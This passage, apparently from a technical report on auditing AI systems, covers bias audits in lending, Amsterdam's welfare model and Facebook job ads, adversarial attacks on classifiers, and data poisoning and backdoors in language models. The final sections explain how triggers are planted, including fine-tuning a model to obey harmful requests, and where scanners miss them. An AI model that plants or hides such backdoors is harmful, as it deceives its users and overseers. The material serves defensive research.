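In such a search, the analyst trains many versions of the model, for example by removing features or penalising disparities during training, and compares each version's accuracy with its impact ratio. Because equally accurate models can make different mistakes, a search may find one with a smaller disparity without losing accuracy. Relman Colfax found an alternative with a smaller disparity, but Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy. The audit had measured the trade-off, but there was no accepted limit on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up, and the two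 sides still disagreed about this in Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Audits of lending can remain disputed even when lenders record applicants' race, as American mortgage lenders do. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential mortgage data that also included credit scores. Differences in credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of the gap in refusals between minority and white applicants, leaving one to two percentage points unexplained. An auditor without those details could easily mistake most of the gap for unequal treatment by the lender. But a credit score can reflect past discrimination, so a gap that the score explains may still need justifying.

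Rejected applicants present a harder problem, because the lender's records don't show whether they would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 200 of 500 applicants from one group, and 180 of the 200 repay. To test for equal opportunity, the auditor needs the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approved. If 30% of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, that share is 180 out of 270, or 67%. If 70% would have repaid, it is 180 out of 390, or 46%.

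Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes from similar applicants whom they approved. This assumes the two groups are alike in everything the model doesn't record, which nobody can check from the same records. A lender could instead approve some of the rejected applicants at random. If it lent to 30 of the 300 and half repaid, it would have 15 bad loans, and the 95% interval for the whole rejected group's repayment rate would run from about 32% to 68%. The share of creditworthy applicants approved could then be anywhere from 47% to 65%. That range is hardly narrower than before, so a useful estimate would require a much larger experiment.

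### Welfare

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to build a fair model for detecting errors in welfare applications, and it released enough evidence for outsiders to see what went wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts Amsterdam with Rotterdam, which said it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and with a French benefits agency that had never audited its model for bias.

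Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored applications on 15 features, none of which was the applicant's sex or ethnic background. It sent applications with a score above 0.56 to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained it on past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, although they normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city admitted that these judgements were open to interpretation.

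The city wanted each group to have the same share of people wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All flags, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
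| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures but better on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

Equal rates on the city's measure would still have left a large gap on another. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups, but an innocent applicant would probably care more about the third row, which shows how often innocent people were flagged.

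Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then retrained the model, giving Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases judged worth investigating, and the reverse among the other cases. The gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

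From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than the old process and found problems at about the same rate. The city shelved it that November.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Live applicants differed from those in the training data, and the threshold was probably too low, though a low threshold alone wouldn't explain the reversal. Some of the change may have been chance. If a model wrongly flagged 50 of 500 men and 61 of 500 women, the error rate would be 22% higher for women, but the difference would not be statistically significant. Passing a test on old cases did not show that the model would be fair in use, and a short pilot revealed problems that years of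 preparation had missed.

Privacy law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for the city to run. The city then returned totals for eight ways of dividing applicants into groups. This arrangement could work elsewhere, but it required trusting the organization being audited. The tests also revealed that the city could not recreate its own division of the data into training and test cases. Some of its new figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the broad results held.

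The city had also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. A bias audit could measure whether the model flagged some groups of recipients more than others, but it could not determine whether the city should score recipients at all.

### Job advertising

Auditors need far less cooperation to study job advertising, because anyone can buy an advertisement. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting men or women, and checked whom Facebook showed them to. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the audience for an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% for one for mechanics. If equal numbers of men and women were available to see the mechanic advertisement, the impact ratio for women was 6/94, or 0.06. Sampling error couldn't explain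 such a gap, because even with only 1,000 viewers, the 95% interval around 6% would be about 1.5 percentage points either way.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's way of delivering job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Neither ruling is legally binding. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling, arguing that it uses its algorithm to find the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

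Global Witness's test can't refute that explanation, because it measures who saw the advertisements, not who would have wanted the jobs. Meta may be right that more men would click on the mechanic's advertisement. But a woman can pick up a sports magazine and see the advertisements in it, whereas she can't know about a vacancy that Facebook never shows her. An algorithm that learns from past clicks may also keep showing men and women the jobs that each has traditionally done.

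In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested part of Meta's argument. They advertised pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications but whose current workforces differed, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for Instacart, where most were women. Both advertisements ran at the same time with the same target audience, so differences in who was online or qualified should affect them equally. On Facebook, women made up a larger share of the audience for the Instacart advertisement than for the Domino's one, while LinkedIn showed no such difference. Qualifications therefore can't fully explain Facebook's skew, although women may have been more interested in working for Instacart.

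Researchers in several countries have repeated the basic finding. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that the audience for American job advertisements was 85% women for supermarket cashiers and 90% men for lumber workers. Napolitano cites similar patterns in Germany and Switzerland. Ethnicity is harder to study than sex because Facebook tells advertisers the sex and age of their audience but not its ethnicity.

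### The five domains compared

| Domain | True outcomes | Group data | Outside access | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Known for test photographs | Recorded for volunteers and custody photographs | Laboratories can run the algorithm | Easy with the same images, harder in the street |
| Health care | Diagnoses, which may reflect unequal care | Often in patient records | Needs an agreement with a hospital | Possible, but results can change between hospitals |
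| Credit | Missing for rejected applicants | Recorded for US mortgages, usually inferred for other loans | Quotes are open to outsiders, models rarely | Rare for lenders' own models |
| Welfare | Investigators' judgements | Partly held by the authority | Depends on the authority | Partial in Amsterdam, through totals |
| Job advertising | Not needed to measure who saw an advertisement | Sex and age from the platform | Open to anyone who buys an advertisement | Similar results in several countries |

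Face recognition has the most mature audit methods. Credit probably has the weakest evidence, since an auditor may have to estimate both which group each person belongs to and their outcome. Job advertising ranks higher than its lack of data on true outcomes would suggest, because outsiders can repeat the audits without the system owner's help, although those audits answer only a narrow question.

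Good measurements have not reliably led to action. British police kept a face recognition setting they knew to be biased, and Meta rejected a ruling based on a gap of almost 90 percentage points. The developer of the health-care tool changed the outcome it predicts, and Amsterdam stopped its pilot, even though the evidence in those two cases was harder to obtain and easier to dispute. Both organisations had helped to produce the evidence about their own systems.

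## Testing classifiers against manipulated inputs

The bias audits described so far test systems on ordinary cases. In a security test, the tester changes the input to make the system err. The simplest targets are classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories such as malicious and harmless files. The tester usually knows the right category, so errors are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether a stronger attack would have caused more.

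### How the threat model changes the result

A threat model for a classifier has to specify which changes an attacker may make to the input. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked one Windows malware detector under two threat models. In both, the attacker wanted the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless.

The white-box attacker knew the detector's weights and could slightly alter any of the numbers it computes from a file. This attack always succeeded. The black-box attacker could only submit files and read the scores, and had to rewrite the program in ways that kept it working. This attack succeeded 13% of the time. The attackers differed in both what they knew and what they could change, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

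Training the detector on examples of one attack cut that attack's success rate, to as low as 3.2% for the white-box attack and 5.1% for the black-box one. Training on either attack did not protect the detector against the other, so a buyer learns very little from being told only that a detector blocks 97% of attacks.

Black-box attackers can also do much better than 13%. In *REPLICANT* (2026), the attacker built a copy of an Android malware detector, practised on it, and then evaded the real detector 78.8% of the time, with at most 20 queries per program. The copy had the same design as the real detector but different training data, which is close to the best case for an outside attacker.

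### Searching for an adversarial example

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Let x be an input that the model correctly puts in class c, and let ε be the largest change that the threat model allows. An adversarial example is any valid input z for which

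distance(x, z) ≤ ε, and the model's top class for z is not c.

The most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. For images whose colour values run from 0 to 255, a typical limit is 8/255, so the attacker can raise or lower every value by up to 8, a change people can hardly see.

To find z, the tester maximises the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the loss.

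1. Start from the original image or a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient for every colour value.
3. Move each value a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Trim any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 100 times or more, and check whether the top class has changed.

Each round replaces z with P(z + η × sign(∇L(z, c))), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, η is the step size and P is the trimming.

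Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are many of them. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the total shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or nearly 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02. A model can therefore classify images with random noise correctly and still misclassify images changed by an attacker.

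A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after a search for adversarial examples. This figure is an upper limit, since a better search might find examples that the first one missed.

### Defences that failed once testers adapted

Many defences have looked strong only because the search for adversarial examples missed ones that existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven hid the gradient instead of removing the weakness. For example, a defence might round every colour value before classifying the image. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

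Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by computing the gradient with a smooth approximation of them. When a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Adversarial training held up better. In this method, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. The version they tested was still 47% accurate under attack.

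They also listed five signs of a failed search. One is that an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails, and another is that a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a search may have failed even if it shows none of these signs.

A classifier can look robust by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers that read voters' marks on ballots were so confident in their answers that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. This made them look robust until the researchers used a different loss function.

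The obvious remedy is to test each defence with an attack designed specifically against it, called an adaptive attack, but this takes skill. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

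It is still easy to overestimate a defence by testing it only against attackers who don't know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways of cleaning up the images that AI agents see on web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8% against one who did.

### Standard attacks and leaderboards

Croce and Hein automated as much of the testing as they could with AutoAttack, which the tester doesn't have to tune. It combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients and so still works when a defence hides them. When they applied it to more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

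RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models using AutoAttack but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which can lower a model's score substantially. One model, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack cut this to 73.10%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. A credible test needs both kinds of attack, because AutoAttack gives different testers nearly the same number, while an adaptive attack can get closer to a model's true robustness but depends on who carries it out.

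These are the leading results on three sets of everyday images. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench (April 2026), and the ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Images | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
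| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure is probably too high, because it comes from a MeanSparse model and doesn't include corrections from adaptive attacks. On the two CIFAR sets, such attacks lowered MeanSparse models' scores by 2 to 3 points.

Classifiers have become more accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model's accuracy under attack is 0%, and an adversarially trained model from 2018 reaches 44%. Much of the improvement since then comes from larger models and more training data. Wang et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used a far larger collection of images and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points. But even the best CIFAR-10 model gets about one image in four wrong under attack, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this task a "toy" problem.

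The leaderboard also doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy developers give up for robustness. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones of the same design or, in about half of the comparisons, a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at the limits in the table, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. A hospital that chose a robust model might therefore accept more everyday mistakes to protect against an attack that may never happen.

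Each result applies to only one kind of change. A model trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leaderboard's models under three distance measures and reports failures that testing with a single measure would miss.

### Proving that no small change works

Certified robustness is a proof that no change smaller than a given size to an input alters the model's output, so it also holds against attacks invented later that stay within that limit. A search for such changes can't rule them out, even if it finds none.

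Randomised smoothing is the main method for large models. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up wins pB. The answer then cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than the radius

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

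where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof works because shifting an image also shifts its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. After a shift of size r, the top class's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). At r = 0.64, this lower limit falls from 90% to 50% and the upper limit for the runner-up rises from 10% to 50%, so the top class must still win for any smaller shift.

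Unlike the distance used in the leaderboard results above, the radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by about 3/255. The 8/255 limit allows a total change of up to 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover the usual test. Spread evenly over a standard ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.64 is less than half of 1/255 per value. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

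More noise increases the radius if the shares stay the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. The shares are estimates. If the top class wins 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that its true share is at least about 87%, which reduces the radius to 0.56. Running the model 1,000 times for every decision also takes a lot of computation. The proof shows that the smoothed classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. It does not apply if the provider certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the faster original.

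### Formal verification

Formal verification analyzes the model's own arithmetic, without added noise. The simplest version calculates the range of values each part of the network could take. If input a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and input b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tester repeats this calculation through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

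The ranges quickly become too wide. If two parts of a network both equal a, their difference is always zero, but a method that treats them separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, these errors add up until the test can't prove anything, even about a robust model. Exact methods avoid this by checking each combination of units being on or off. Fifty undecided units could produce more than a million billion combinations, although good software can rule out many of them at once.

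Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this lowers accuracy. RobustBench lists one verified CIFAR-10 model, a five-layer network from 2020. Its accuracy is 44.73% without an attack and provably at least 32.24% under any attack within the 8/255 limit. AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure under attack is between 32.24% and 32.64%. The leading model scores 73.71% under attack but has no proven lower limit. The leaderboard focuses on unverified models, so this old entry shows the trade-off rather than the current record for verification.

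Verification is far more practical for the small models that some lenders use. Suppose a credit model adds up three features weighted by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and an applicant could misstate each feature by up to 0.2. The score can then rise by at most 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.18. This one-line calculation proves that an applicant who is 0.30 below the threshold can't pass by misstating these features.

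### What a mathematical bound misses

The credit proof is useful only to the extent that the limit of 0.2 reflects the changes real applicants can make. An applicant may be able to invent a job title but not change a date of birth that the lender checks. Features can also depend on one another. For example, overstating income lowers the debt-to-income ratio. Using the same limit for every feature therefore allows some impossible changes and excludes some easy ones. Limits on text changes have a similar problem, because a job applicant can hide as many extra skills in a résumé as the file will hold.

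*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) says a tester has to specify both the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". For a medical scanner, changes in the radiation dose may matter more than changes made by an attacker. Rando and colleagues treat robustness to small bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. Testing an image classifier only against such changes leaves most realistic ones untested.

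An attacker who alters malware to evade a classifier has to keep the program working, which rules out many changes that seem possible in theory. *Tarallo* (2025) found that this requirement made attacks somewhat less successful but did not stop them. The altered file does not have to look convincing to a person, however, so an attacker can rewrite thousands of bytes in a part of the file that never runs. The number of changed bytes is therefore a poor measure of what a real attacker could do.

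Physical attacks have to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier tests on academic models had suggested.

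One likely reason is that commercial systems store the signs they detect. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign from the model in 90% of video frames, the sign appears in 20 frames, and a single detection is enough for the system to store it. If the frames are independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Storing signs makes it easier to plant a fake one. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that fools the model in only 10% of frames has an 88% chance of fooling it at least once. A test of the model alone would rate the hiding attack as more effective, although the fake sign is more likely to succeed against the full system.

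An attacker can also bypass the strongest part of a system by fooling another part. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify a file's type and send the file to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing just 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. The file then went to the wrong scanner, so the attacker never had to evade the right one. A white-box attack was realistic because Google had published the model weights that Gmail used.

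The 90% figure measures only how often Magika was wrong. The team also got malware past Gmail's entire detection system, but only as a proof of concept. They then worked with Google's engineers to build a defence that relies partly on keeping some details secret. Even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time against the defended version, which Google put into use. This result is more useful than a leaderboard ranking, but few outside testers get this much cooperation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act covers whole systems, while research mostly tests models.

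### Whether some groups are easier to attack

The standard leaderboards use CIFAR-10, which consists of images of animals and vehicles, so they can't show whether attacks succeed more often against some groups of people. Some evidence comes from *Fairness Through Robustness* (2021), in which Nanda and others tested image classifiers on several datasets, including two of faces. In almost all cases they found subgroups, some defined by race or sex, for which the models were less robust.

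A model can be equally accurate for two groups but less confident for one of them. Suppose a smoothed face classifier identifies everyone correctly, but it assigns the correct class to 90% of the noisy copies of each image in one group and 75% in the other, with the rest all assigned to a single wrong class. With noise of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 for the first group and 0.34 for the second. A bias audit of ordinary accuracy would find no difference, although the second group has only about half the guaranteed protection.

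To measure the difference, a tester runs the same attack on both groups and counts only the images that the model classified correctly beforehand. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 60% for one group and from 85% to 50% for the other. Both groups lose 35 percentage points, but the attack succeeds on 37% of the first group's correctly classified images and 41% of the second's. Small samples are also a problem. To detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 40% with 80% power, the tester needs about 350 correctly classified images from each group.

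The people harmed by a gap depend on the system. If face recognition controls access to a bank account, people whose faces are easier to imitate are at greater risk of fraud. The police tests in Britain found more false matches for Black women than for other groups at some thresholds, so an impostor might need a smaller change to pass as one of them. But those tests used unaltered photographs, so they measured accidental errors and don't show whether the groups would also differ under attack.

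## Testing for poisoned training data, hidden triggers and data leaks

Manipulated inputs exploit mistakes that a finished model already makes, but an attacker who can alter the training data can introduce new ones. An attacker who can only query the model may find out whose records the developer used to train it. A model with either problem can do well on an ordinary accuracy test.

Suppose someone adds 20 fake employee records to a hiring tool's training data, all with top ratings and the same obscure certificate. No genuine record contradicts this pattern, so the tool may learn to recommend anyone who lists the certificate. An accuracy test or bias audit of 500 applicants will show normal results if none of them lists it. Adding the fake records is called data poisoning, the certificate is a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it switches on is a backdoor.

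### How few documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

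With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no harder to poison, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

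The backdoor in the pretraining experiment made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

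Later training can remove much of the effect of another kind of poisoning. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted text in public discussion pages to make models prefer one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This attack had no trigger, so the result may not apply to backdoors. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. Developers therefore can't use the figure of 250 as a safety limit.

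### Checking the training data

The most direct defence is to check where the data came from. A developer records each file's source, download date and digital fingerprint. A matching fingerprint later proves that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that it was clean when recorded. Text from the public web may already have been poisoned by that point. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest models.

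An outlier check looks for records that differ from the rest, such as a document that turns into gibberish or a group of records that share a rare phrase and an unexpected label. It needs access to the data but not necessarily to the model. Suppose 250 of a developer's 200 million documents are poisoned, and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. Only 25 poisoned documents would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment. But the developer would also lose about 2 million clean documents, and an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents so that 250 remained. Well-written propaganda is also much harder to filter than gibberish.

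An outlier check that finds nothing therefore proves little unless the developer knows what the check can catch. To find out, the developer can plant harmless poisoned records in a copy of the data, count how many the check finds, and train a model on the rest. This takes little computing power for a small credit model, but for a large language model it is usually practical only at a reduced scale. The check should also cover documents the system looks up while in use, because CEN-CENELEC's draft security standard counts tampering with them as data poisoning.

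### Scanning a finished model for triggers

A company that buys or downloads a model often can't see its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Most scanners use one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's weights, often with a second program trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. Trigger inversion searches for a short piece of text or a small image patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs.

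The largest test of such scanners was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The main metric was AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. The PICCOLO scanner reached about 0.9 on text models, and the BAIT scanner reached a perfect 1.00 in a round on language models.

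BAIT searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed answer tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible start, and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns a high probability after many unrelated prompts. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it depends on the planted answer being a fixed text.

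A scanner with a high AUC can still miss many backdoored models. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. A scanner with an AUC of 0.9 would then find only about 30% of backdoored models if set to flag 1% of clean ones, and about 57% if set to flag 5%.

Scanners may also fail on backdoors that differ from those they were built for. The TrojAI language models had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators took the four scanners that had perfect scores and tried them on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, where the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

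False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop triggers by accident. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A scanner that flags this shortcut has found a real weakness that an attacker could exploit, but not evidence that anyone tampered with the model. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had a similar problem. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the winning team found inputs that produced the planted answers 98.7% of the time, but it scored only 16.7% for recovering the actual triggers.

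Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from finding it. TrojAI scored removal methods by multiplying the share of successful attacks they eliminated by the share of ordinary performance they preserved. In one set of leaderboard results for language models, the best score was 0.52, where 1 would mean complete removal with no loss of ordinary performance. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is clean.

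### Recent scanners for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models that assumes nothing about the trigger or what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signatures that the company found in backdoored models. The scanner prompts a model to reveal poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for phrases that recur in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on a task where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

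This approach depends on the poisoned examples appearing often enough in the model's outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated the backdoor. The paper tested the sampling step rather than Microsoft's whole scanner, but the result suggests that a trigger based on a theme is harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

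Language models can also act as scanners. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) compared a trusted model with fine-tuned versions of it. A script summarised the differences between the weights on one page, and a language model judged whether they showed a security-relevant change that the customer had not requested. Most of the backdoors made generated code contact the wrong internet address. The reviewer wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%, and its detection rate varied widely:

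| Planted backdoor | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Main test: a different ending on the address | 40 of 47 |
| An ending not used when designing the method | 14 of 16 |
| A look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| A backdoor in an adapter, a small add-on to the weights | 0 of 48 |

A check that needed fewer resources did better. When the reviewer was instead given the words that the fine-tuned model had become more likely to write on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 models in the main test and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut used a small model with 270 million weights and did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

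*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) covers backdoors that an attacker plants by editing a few neurons, without poisoned data. A detector based on the size of the weights caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, asked to audit the models directly, wrongly called 47 of 114 edited models clean.

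Even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor like the one in Bulut's main test. Among 10,000 models, the reviewer would flag 8 or 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and about 220 clean ones, so only about 1 flag in 27 would be right. A clean result would lower the chance of such a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600. It would be almost no evidence against a one-character change, which the reviewer never caught.

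### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners can't catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some are undetectable under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

Their black-box result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The attacker can do this to any model but must control what the customer receives. A tester who could inspect the model might notice the added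 check.

The white-box result is stronger but covers fewer models. It applies to certain algorithms that first compute many random combinations of the input and then learn how much weight to give each one. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. No efficient test can detect the substitution, even with access to the weights and the training data. The attacker needs to control only the random numbers and can use the prescribed data and algorithm. A customer who chose those numbers and could verify that the developer used them would block this particular attack.

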